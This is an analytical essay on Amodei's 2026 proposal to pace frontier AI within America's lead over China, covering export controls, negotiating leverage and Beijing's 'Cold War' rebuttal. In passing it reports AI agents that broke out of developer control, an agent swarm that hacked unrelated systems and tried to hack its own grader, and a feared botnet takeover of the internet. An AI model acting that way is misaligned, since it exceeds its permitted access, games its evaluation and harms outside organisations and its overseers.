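# Leverage from a lead in AI: Amodei's argument that a paced American advantage can bring China to negotiate

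## The US–China competition in AI and the September 2026 call to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, proposed that America's leading AI companies slow down, giving up no more time than their lead over China. He said the United States should meanwhile keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and seek an agreement with Beijing on AI safety. By that evening leading figures at three rival companies had publicly backed him. China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea within days.

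Frontier AI usually means the most capable AI models at a given time. The main American developers are Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind; Meta; and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. People disagree about the size of the American lead, which is the number of months by which the best Chinese models trail the best American ones.

Progress at the frontier depends heavily on compute, the computing power available to train and run models. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the American advantage in compute at about nine to one and argues that this is a more real edge than a few months' head start in research. More compute lets a developer run more experiments at once, increasingly with AI models doing the researchers' work. It also lets a country put more AI workers into its economy and, if necessary, its armed forces.

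Washington tries to keep this advantage through export controls, which are government limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad. This summer it also applied export controls to an American company, Anthropic, which suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). But a country short of chips can also try to catch up through distillation. A developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which copies part of the leader's progress without repeating the research behind it. Anthropic wants "a crack down on industrial-scale distillation operations", as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

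Another concern is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable ones. Building a model means writing code, preparing training data, designing tests and running experiments. Once a model can do much of this, it shortens the work on its successor, which can then do more of the work on the next model. This process is already partly automated. Nolan writes that, by Anthropic's account in June, Claude was writing the large majority of the code added to the company's codebase. In a comment reprinted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, from Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, the policy analyst Samuel Hammond distinguishes this partial automation from a closed loop in which models handle everything from data to design. He expects a closed loop to deliver in a day the improvement that now takes three to six months. That number is a guess, and the trend in past release dates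 that he cites gives it little support. But even a much smaller speedup could let progress outrun developers' ability to check what they have built and turn a lead of a few months into a far larger one.

Both governments have reasons to treat AI as a security matter. A model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws is useful to any intelligence service. In a letter that thezvi reprints, Senator Bernie Sanders quotes the head of the CIA calling AI models "akin to digital nuclear weapons". In a May 2026 policy paper quoted by Backer (2026), Anthropic predicts that AI will soon be powerful enough to repress citizens on an unprecedented scale and "even to alter the balance of power among nations". It argues that if China overtook America, authoritarian regimes would shape the rules for AI, having used American compute to get ahead. Anthropic is not neutral, because it competes with Chinese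 developers. But the White House also does not want the United States to lose its edge over China, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report.

Beijing fears American containment. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, a discussion for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Leicht and Singer (2026) attribute Beijing's hostility to American talk of a slowdown partly to its fierce opposition to any American effort to hold back China's economy. Chips are central to that dispute because the limits that protect an American lead also restrict what Chinese industry can buy.

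### Pacing and pausing

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in the development of frontier models, but AI companies continued developing them. The letter's signers included Musk and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, according to Gizmodo.

A pause halts the development of more capable models for a set time or until some condition is met. Pacing slows the growth of capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says explicitly that training would continue. Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

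In a remark relayed by thezvi, Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compared pausing AI development to braking a car. He compared pacing it to not adding a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour, at least until someone can switch the engine off. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate". Pacing in that sense might look like acceleration to anyone outside the companies.

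Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in August, asking them to pause outright and reminding them of their written promises to stop if their models crossed certain danger thresholds. Amodei (2026) rejects a pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

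Pacing requires a speed limit, and therefore a way to measure speed, which is less of a practical problem for a pause. Leicht and Singer write that the limit could, for example, apply to what models can do, how much compute goes into research, or how a company divides its resources between running current models and developing new ones. As of mid-September, the industry had offered little of substance on which to choose, beyond Amodei's own ideas.

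### From the employees' statement to Amodei's essay

In early June, before the summer's alarms, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules.

On 28 July employees of the AI companies took up the issue themselves in a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is a real risk capabilities will then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. It adds that society may need the option to buy time, but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone and the tools for slowing down together do not exist. The statement asks the US government to support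 an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause, but wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support, if necessary. Dean Ball, who signed, thought the tools could start with just the United States and China.

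The statement was published with 1,171 signatures and had nearly 1,400 by mid-September. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety and alignment. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed it as companies. Support among staff was very uneven. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by thezvi, includes Andrew Trask's count from the evening of publication, which used staff numbers from LinkedIn. At Anthropic, 546 people had signed, almost a tenth of the staff, compared with 350 at OpenAI (3.3% of a workforce nearly twice as large) and 199 at Google and its DeepMind unit (1.9%). Together they made up about 4% of the three companies' staff. Musk's company was conspicuously missing. The seniority of the signatories is better evidence of a shift than their number. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence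 Research Institute, which has warned about advanced AI for many years, thought the text understated the danger of AI destroying civilisation, which some experts put at over 90%.

The signatories described a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by pressing on whatever the others do, though all would be better off if all held back. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the companies, none of which could slow down alone without falling behind. Countries face the same dilemma, but no authority can make rules for Washington and Beijing as Washington can for American companies.

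During the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out long computer tasks on their own, had acted outside their developers' control and had in some cases broken into other organisations' systems.

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a post on X after three years of training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making a model's goals match its developers' intentions), replied that Coxon was right about what developers believe. Hubinger put the chance at above 10% within the next decade, as Mok recounts in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (2026). Mok notes that such percentages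 are highly subjective, even when they come from the best-placed experts.

Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested, which makes a financial motive harder to allege. His interview with Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, was more measured than the post. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia of China" inside the industry, which helped people justify pressing ahead. That remark is in tension with any plan that treats the Chinese threat as the fixed limit on how far America can slow down.

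Amodei's essay appeared four days after the resignation. It set out three steps: independent evaluators working inside the companies, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments, especially China.

### What the other executives agreed to

According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Musk was the first to respond, about an hour after the essay appeared. He wrote "Dario is right" but made no commitment. Berkowitz treats this as a shock because Musk had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, but that overlooks the 2023 letter.

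Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, followed at half past twelve and went further. He agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", called giving evaluators employee-like access a great idea, and promised that OpenAI would do the same (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). In an interview released the same day, Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. ABC News reported that he welcomed federal safety standards but did not think OpenAI had to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before acting.

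Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, wrote that evening that the essay pointed "towards the right path forward" and that the details needed working through. He also linked the essay to Google DeepMind's recent proposal for an industry-wide standards body. Of the three, only Altman made a specific commitment that day, which concerned the evaluators, and none of them said how fast AI development should proceed.

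Not everyone in the industry agreed either. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had spoken against slowing down two days before the essay came out, as Parekh notes in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (2026).

Amodei and Altman also differed over China. Huang Tianyuan (黄天媛, 2026), in *阿尔特曼、马斯克，同时给AI踩刹车*, an article on the Chinese site Huxiu, compared the essay with Altman's recent interviews. In Huang's reading, Amodei emphasizes keeping and widening the American lead because it gives American companies room to slow down. Altman emphasizes safety rules common to both countries, so that neither accepts a loss of control to reach superintelligence first. These could be two stages of one policy, but they could also conflict if the measures that widen the lead make Beijing less willing to agree on rules.

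In mid-September, neither government was ready to take part. China's foreign ministry called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering", and President Trump had indicated he was not interested. Leicht and Singer think China's position may well change if its companies begin to see catastrophic risks in their own models. That reason for agreement would have nothing to do with American strength.

Amodei's plan still relies on American strength. If American companies slow down and Chinese companies do not, the lead shrinks each month, and the slowdown has to end when the lead is gone. An agreement would remove that deadline. Amodei hopes that the lead, while it lasts, also gives the United States leverage to get better terms, because refusing a deal would hurt China more than America. Can a country that slows down while it is ahead use its position to obtain an agreement?

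## Amodei's argument: slow down within the lead, then negotiate

Amodei argues for slowing down mainly on safety grounds and treats China as a limit on doing so. In the September essay, he gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first, he writes, is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement. The second is what he calls the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that is no better aligned could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

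Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones they had. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models act in the world and sometimes misbehave, which gives researchers something to study. He believes that if developers had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and spent it on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

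His plan has three steps, which he says need not come strictly in order. In the first, each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, continuous access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. They would also make it possible to check a promise to slow down, because a company cannot see inside its rivals. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else, and by November it had begun working with such evaluators.

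Next, companies in democratic countries would agree to common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Parts of this would be legally difficult without government support. In the November essay, Amodei outlines legislation for this step, with rules on risk assessment, auditing and embedded evaluators; a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement; and measures to pace frontier development more generally.

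Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei is much more hesitant about this step, writing that governments should attempt it "to the extent this is possible" and take the difficulty of verification seriously. But he accepts that pacing AI development worldwide will require China's cooperation, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' report *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

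### How far America can slow down

Until China cooperates, Amodei wants any American slowdown to be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes this limit and his reason for it, which is that Chinese projects that are not pacing themselves will pull ahead if American companies slow down by more than their lead.

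The rule limits the total delay, however much companies slow down. Suppose, for illustration, that the lead is six months and both countries have been progressing at the same speed. If American companies halve their speed, they lose a month of lead every two months, and China catches up after a year. If they stop altogether, China catches up after six months. Either way, America has given up six months of progress. But if Chinese developers depend on copying American models as heavily as Anthropic believes, an American slowdown would slow them too, and the lead would last longer than in this example.

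*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Amodei explains what he fears. Amodei begins by agreeing with the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". Four days before Amodei's essay appeared, Bessent had said that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. Amodei instead argues that the danger determines how long a slowdown can last.

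He gives two reasons for the fear. First, Chinese developers might lose control of their models, a danger he says American companies are "carefully preventing". Second, if China did keep control, it could use AI to dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones.

Shultz objects that Amodei has no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about alignment. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, had given some relevant figures in May. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results by the previous year. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique to bypass safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are about transparency and misuse, and they show little about how likely a Chinese model is to escape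 its developer's control, which is the risk Amodei has in mind. *2028* also acknowledges that a growing number of Chinese researchers worry about safety.

The words "carefully preventing" are harder to defend. Shultz calls the claim patently untrue, and Amodei himself writes that incidents similar to OpenAI's, though less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Amodei needs only the weaker claim that American developers are more careful than Chinese ones, which may well be right.

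Amodei's fullest account of the military danger is in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He imagines a data center holding the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million assigned to military strategy, 10 million to making drones, 10 million to weapons research, and so on. He suggests that a country three years behind in AI might be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines.

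Bauschard agrees that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds this part of the argument vague. A country can lead in AI models, cyber defense, robotics or manufacturing without leading in all of them. Drones require minerals, factories, energy and trained units as well as AI. To Bauschard, the lead that matters is a specific gap in what one side can do to the other, large enough to defeat countermeasures and lasting beyond the next model release.

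Bauschard does not draw out one consequence of this criticism. Amodei's comparison assumes a gap of three years, while the lead he proposes to use up is much shorter. If a few months' advantage would not let China dominate America, the limit on slowing down need not be so strict. But a few months' American advantage would then be no great threat to China either, and would provide little leverage. Amodei can argue that recursive self-improvement will soon make a month's lead matter far more than it does today, and his plan depends on something like that being true.

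### How the plan would protect the lead

Amodei treats the lead as something that can change. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asks Washington to ban sales to China of powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them, and to act against smuggling and against Chinese companies' remote use of data centers abroad. He also wants action against unauthorized distillation and better security at the AI companies.

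Each measure addresses a different way of catching up. A ban on selling chips limits what Chinese developers can buy now, and a ban on selling chipmaking equipment limits what Chinese factories can make later. Neither ban works if Chinese developers get access to the chips anyway. Anthropic notes in its May paper that US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. It also cites a report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centers. American law did not prevent this because it covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. Anthropic says distillation also takes some compute, so stricter chip controls would make it harder too. Theft would be the quickest way to catch up, because someone who copied a finished model's files would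 have the model itself, and its developer would lose whatever lead time it had meant to spend making the model safe.

Amodei predicts that these measures, if companies and the government carry them out well, would slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", as quoted by Global Times. He calls this the period when AI matters most geopolitically. Anthropic has particularly emphasized hardware. In Senate testimony in December 2025, Chhabra (2025) described access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools as the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

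The plan relies heavily on widening the lead. Amodei says that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. In May, Anthropic put the current lead at "at least several months" and thought that better controls might widen it to 12 to 24 months. Under his rule of slowing down within the lead, a lead of several months would not provide the time he wants, but the wider one might. He expects the measures to widen the lead over three to five years, yet he fears that a swarm could seize the internet within one year. A slowdown that starts soon would therefore have to rely on whatever lead exists now.

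In *AI: Between Two Monsters*, Douglas (2026) doubts that the measures would do much, because smugglers already get chips through, Chinese companies can lease computing power abroad, and China can steal the models. Anthropic agrees that most of this is true today but treats it as a reason for stricter enforcement. They disagree about how much enforcement could reduce the leakage, and neither Douglas's list of loopholes nor Anthropic's can settle that.

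### How the idea developed

Amodei wanted democracies to lead in AI long before he wanted anyone to slow down. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage, even a temporary one, by securing the AI supply chain and keeping chips from adversaries. The coalition would have military superiority and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. He hoped that even its adversaries would eventually be better off accepting the same bargain than continuing to compete. This was already an argument about leverage, but the bargain concerned the whole political order and required adversaries to give up competing with democracies.

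In January 2025 Amodei emphasized winning, arguing in the Wall Street Journal that the incoming Trump administration could secure a "historic advantage" for America and its allies (Amodei, 2025). Later that month DeepSeek released a model that came close to the American frontier, and Amodei responded that export controls had become "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, quoted that line when it interviewed him. In the interview he said that three to five American companies had been able to build models at or near the frontier, and that one Chinese company now could too.

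The line came from Amodei's post *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, which contrasted a future in which both the US and China have powerful AI with one in which only the US and its allies do, at least for a time. He thought that this temporary lead might become durable, because AI models can help build better models. That prospect could make a lead valuable in negotiations, but it also gives China good reason to fear one.

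Amodei made the link to safety a year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He argued that denying chips to autocracies for a few years would give democracies a buffer, which they could use to build AI more carefully and still stay ahead. The September rule follows almost directly from this. It adds a definite limit and a call for companies to start slowing down.

Anthropic's paper of 14 May 2026 sets out two scenarios for 2028. In one, American policymakers have tightened export controls, enforced them against smuggling and remote access, and disrupted distillation. The best American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. China does not match America's 2028 models until 2029 or 2030, which gives democracies time to set the rules. American AI spreads through the world economy, more countries join the American side, and their support strengthens the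 lead further.

In the other scenario, policymakers have left the loopholes open or loosened the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China adopts them faster in its economy and armed forces. Chinese data centers win customers in poorer countries because they are cheap and good enough. America has no security advantage in AI, although its companies invented much of the technology. Anthropic also argues that a close race makes safety work harder at home, because companies feel pressure to release models sooner and governments hesitate to regulate.

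In the paper's first scenario, Anthropic writes that the United States "gains significant leverage with which to incentivize cooperation from Beijing" on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. It also calls a lead a prerequisite for obtaining "favorable terms with authoritarian states", and says a large lead would help its own efforts to discuss safety with AI experts in China. This last claim is more modest, because experts can exchange research without their governments conceding anything.

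Anthropic chose what to include in these illustrative scenarios and left out, for example, a future in which America is far ahead and China still refuses to cooperate. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a critique of the paper in the ChinAI newsletter, traces the two scenarios to Amodei's January 2025 post and disputes seven assumptions behind them, including the assumption that the decisive actions must all fall within a couple of years. The paper also contributed to an ongoing debate. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* points out that it came out during President Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating chip controls.

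The May paper includes no slowdown. In its first scenario, the lead that produces leverage keeps growing, and American companies keep releasing models that greatly improve on their predecessors. In September, Amodei proposed using up part or all of the lead. The claim about leverage therefore comes from a plan that differs from his current one on whether the lead grows, which is the difference that matters for bargaining.

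In between, in June, he returned to the coalition of democracies. Its members would share chips with one another, deny them to adversaries, and defend each other. They would make membership "as attractive as possible" and make clear the disadvantages of staying outside. Ideally the whole world would join, but members would have to reject AI-powered repression, which for China's government would mean changing how it rules. Amodei recognizes that some regimes may never accept this, in which case the coalition would be in the best position to "contain and outcompete" them. Pacing would require much less of China, which would only have to limit how fast it develops AI. That makes agreement more plausible than under the 2024 plan, although Amodei has not withdrawn the larger ambition.

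### Why China would negotiate

Amodei and American officials have suggested more than one reason for China to negotiate, and not all of them involve American strength.

Bessent made the most direct claim that the American lead brings China to negotiate. On 14 May, the day Anthropic published its paper, American and Chinese delegations were discussing AI guardrails at the Beijing summit. Bessent told CNBC that keeping the lead was of the utmost importance and that it was why Beijing was interested in talking (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Reuters). He was in a position to know what the Chinese side had said, but a negotiator also has a strong reason to credit his own country's strength. China also had its own reasons to cooperate, since the talks were about keeping powerful models away from criminals and terrorists.

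Amodei's own example of a possible agreement is a treaty against using AI to make weapons for bioterrorism. He told CBS News after the September essay that America and China could probably sign one. "Even the Chinese don't want that," he said, which Shultz found condescending. If neither country wants terrorists to have such weapons, China would gain from the treaty whether it was ahead or behind in AI.

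Amodei's theory of how leaders influence others is about companies. In the November essay he describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts a responsible practice, attracts good staff because of it, and so pushes its rivals to copy it. This works better for the company in the lead, he writes, because it can "pull others upward with more force". He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. It is hard to see an equivalent between governments. China does not have to match American safety policy to keep its engineers, and Amodei wants to cut off much of the trade through which American practices might otherwise spread.

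Amodei's language may also get in the way of negotiation. In a letter to Singapore's Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser argues that China is unlikely to negotiate after being called "authoritarian", a "grave danger" and "militarily existential". The adviser cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against common threats, but admits that the study did not cover the leaders who make such decisions.

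Douglas describes Amodei's plan as a bet that America can gain time to negotiate "from a position of strength". The phrase is Douglas's, but it fairly describes the argument formed by combining Amodei's September essay with Anthropic's May paper. The full argument, with the missing steps supplied, is as follows.

1. AI is advancing faster than developers can make it safe, and an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. Amodei states this.
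2. A Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous, so American companies should slow down by no more than their own lead. Amodei states this as well.
3. Export controls, action against smuggling and distillation, and better security would widen the lead and so make room for a longer slowdown. Amodei predicts the wider lead. The longer slowdown follows from his rule.
4. Sooner or later the lead runs out, and the slowdown has to end unless China slows down too. Amodei says that pacing worldwide requires China's cooperation, and the deadline again follows from his rule.
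5. China will accept better terms when it is far behind than when it is close. Anthropic says roughly this about AI governance in general. Its application to an agreement on pacing is a reconstruction.
6. If China refuses, American companies can return to full speed and use their much greater compute to pull further ahead. China would therefore gain something from an agreement that kept them slow. This is a reconstruction.
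7. The two sides can verify an agreement well, or can make it so narrow that cheating would not be catastrophic. According to Douglas, Amodei sets this as a condition for any deal. The argument also needs the condition to be achievable.

Amodei concludes that the United States should slow down while it is ahead, protect its lead, and seek a verifiable agreement with China before that lead is gone.

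Amodei's argument needs the threat to return to full speed because leverage depends on China being better off accepting a deal than refusing one. Export controls give China no reason to accept if they stay in place either way. In November Amodei summed up his third step as seeking coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls", which suggests that he would not trade them away. China's main gain from agreeing would then be American restraint. But the threat is awkward for Amodei, who thinks full speed could end in catastrophe. China might doubt that America would carry it out, or might expect American companies to speed up anyway once they had solved their safety problems.

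Slowing down also uses up the lead that America needs for bargaining. If America uses its whole lead on safety, it has none left to negotiate with, and China may see that it only needs to wait. The argument works best if America uses part of its lead, keeps the rest in reserve, and replaces what it uses by holding China back. The slowdown would then be shorter than Amodei's rule allows, and success would depend even more on the controls.

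### Whether Amodei would accept a pause

On 7 December, Betz (2026) reported for Fox Business, in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, that Amodei would support a pause in frontier development, but only as a verifiable global freeze that included China. Amodei warned against the United States delaying alone. A week earlier, he had dismissed a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

The two statements are compatible on the main point. When Amodei rejected a pause in November, he wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A verified freeze that bound China would remove that objection. If he also thinks such a freeze is out of reach for now, he can call a pause infeasible and still say he would accept one.

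"Undesirable" is harder to reconcile, because he gave two other reasons: AI has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. A global freeze would postpone the benefits just as a unilateral pause would, and if developers can build AI safely at a measured pace, there is less need to stop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Most likely, Amodei prefers pacing to a pause even if China takes part, but would accept a verified freeze if one were offered. He may also have changed his position slightly within a week.

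Amodei's warning against delaying alone makes sense only as a warning against a unilateral pause, or against any delay longer than the lead. Taken literally, it would rule out his own plan, in which American companies slow down before China has agreed to anything.

He also makes an exception that does not mention China. He writes that if Anthropic came to believe it was impossible to build AI safely, "we would stop". A single company can promise this without breaking the rule about the lead, because its American competitors would carry on. It would be much harder for the United States to make the same promise, and Amodei does not say what the country should do if all its leading developers reached that conclusion while China pressed ahead.

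Amodei fears that a country that secretly broke a deal could dramatically shift the balance of power, and by that test a global freeze would also be the most demanding agreement. A single hidden training project could put the cheater ahead under a freeze, whereas a ban on AI-designed bioweapons might still work despite some cheating.

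## Beijing's reading: containment presented as safety

Amodei's argument depends on China's leaders seeing a widening American lead and deciding that they should settle. The Chinese officials and experts who responded in September instead took the lead to be the plan's real purpose and safety to be the excuse. The government said little, and most of the detailed argument came from a state newspaper and the experts it interviewed.

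### What the ministries said

Two days after the essay appeared, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered a question about it at a regular press conference. He said that all parties should work together on AI, and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance (Castillo and Chan, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). The ministry had taken a similar position in June, when another spokesperson, Mao Ning, said that AI did not belong to the major countries alone and should not become an arena of confrontation (Xinhua, *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation*, 2026).

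On 8 September the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusation further evidence that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". Stan presented almost the same words as a reply to Amodei, but this is probably a mix-up, since the ministry made its statement three days before Amodei's essay came out.

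The commerce ministry's statement gives the fullest official view of measures that Amodei wants to strengthen. The ministry argues that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and that American companies have disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models in their own research reports. In its view, Washington is tying the interests of particular companies to national security and using its security agencies to interfere in ordinary business. It says the aim is to preserve American monopolies in computing power and data, so that only the United States can win. Reuters' *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism'* (2026) reports that the ministry had already accused Washington of "AI hegemonism" in July.

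One answer to the charge of double standards is that Chinese developers release many of their models openly for others to build on, as the ministry points out, while American companies object to the copying of theirs. But the ministry also disputes the terms American companies set, particularly the broad geographic restrictions in their user agreements, which it considers unfair. So the dispute is partly about whether a company may decide which countries can learn from its models.

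Beijing had no American offer to accept or reject. Amodei holds no public office, and President Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown the day after the essay appeared. Chinese spokespeople repeated earlier positions. Their statements are good evidence of how the Chinese government regards American restrictions, but much weaker evidence of how it would treat a proposal from the White House.

### The "Cold War" charge

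On 13 September Global Times, a state-run newspaper, published an editorial calling Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Its editorials show what Chinese authorities are happy to see in print, but they are not government statements. According to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026), Global Times said Amodei's real aim was to curb China's AI development, uphold an American monopoly in advanced technology and shut China out of global AI governance.

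The Chinese version of the editorial describes the order of Amodei's plan quite accurately. In its summary, he would first choke off China's access to technology to open up a gap, and then seek to negotiate a joint slowdown, with conditions. This is close to the argument about bargaining from strength, as seen from China. Global Times understood that Amodei wants an agreement but objected to how he means to get one, calling the attempt to discuss global AI safety while containing China a fantasy.

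Global Times opposes containment partly on safety grounds. It argues that China is among the largest and most open suppliers of AI, so a slowdown that leaves it out would be pointless. It also argues that dividing the global industry would mean more costly trial and error and a greater risk of losing control of AI. The newspaper does not explain how, but one possible reason is that developers who cannot learn from one another's failures are more likely to repeat them. Its accusation that Amodei wants to exclude China from AI governance is harder to defend, because the newspaper itself describes him as seeking negotiations.

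The Cold War charge also predates the essay. Wang and Zhang (2026) made it in June in *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, a China Daily article about Washington's demand that Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In that case, Anthropic was the company being restricted. Wang and Zhang apply the Cold War label to the use of national security to decide who may have advanced AI, whichever American institution decides.

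Xiang Ligang, a longtime observer of Chinese technology policy, told Global Times that Amodei's argument was biased and contradictory. Xiang said that Amodei accepts that pacing AI development worldwide requires cooperation with China, yet he wants to restrict China's chips, computing power and access to models, and says openly that he hopes to widen the American lead.

These two aims are compatible in principle. Governments often restrict a country to bring it to the table, then lift the restrictions as part of a deal. Xiang's objection is much stronger if the restrictions will stay whatever China does, as Amodei's remark about holding the line on export controls suggests. China would then be limiting its own AI development while the United States continued to limit it too. Lizzi C. Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, raised a question with Castillo and Chan that Beijing is bound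 to ask: if Washington wants China's help with frontier safety while denying it frontier compute, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Amodei has not given a detailed answer.

### Anthropic's commercial interest

Xiao Qian, vice dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, told Global Times that Amodei wants further restrictions on Chinese companies to protect Anthropic's commercial position. Anthropic keeps its models closed and sells access to them. Chinese developers release open models that compete on cost and performance, and programmers around the world increasingly build on them.

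The price difference is large. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), published months before Amodei's essay, cites a comparison of 11 leading models by the American company Morph. Generating 50 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models process, reportedly cost two to three times as much with Anthropic's models as with comparable OpenAI ones, and dozens of times as much as with DeepSeek's. Analysts at Fudan University made a milder version of the point about Amodei's June policy essay, noting that its proposals overlap closely with Anthropic's commercial interests.

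Commercial interest does not explain everything. Amodei was already calling for democracies to keep chips from their adversaries in October 2024, three months before DeepSeek came close to the American frontier. Slowing down would also hurt a company that charges high prices because its models are the best, since cheaper competitors could catch up. It would hurt much less if the government held those competitors back at the same time, as Amodei proposes. That combination makes sense both for someone worried about safety who also fears China and for someone protecting a business, so the plan alone is not enough to establish Amodei's motive.

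Liu Shaoshan used to work with Amodei and now directs research on embodied AI (AI for robots and other physical machines) at an institute in Shenzhen. He told Global Times that once people see AI as a technology that will decide national security and the future of civilization, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary technology company. Politicians then pay it more attention, competitors find it harder to enter the market, and investors value it more highly, he said. When the essay appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing for possible stock market debuts that could value them at many hundreds of billions of dollars.

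Liu said that people should take the long-term risks of AI seriously. His argument is also weaker than it first appears. Strategic importance invites government control, as Anthropic had learned from the June restrictions, so a company looking only for a higher valuation might prefer to seem a little less important.

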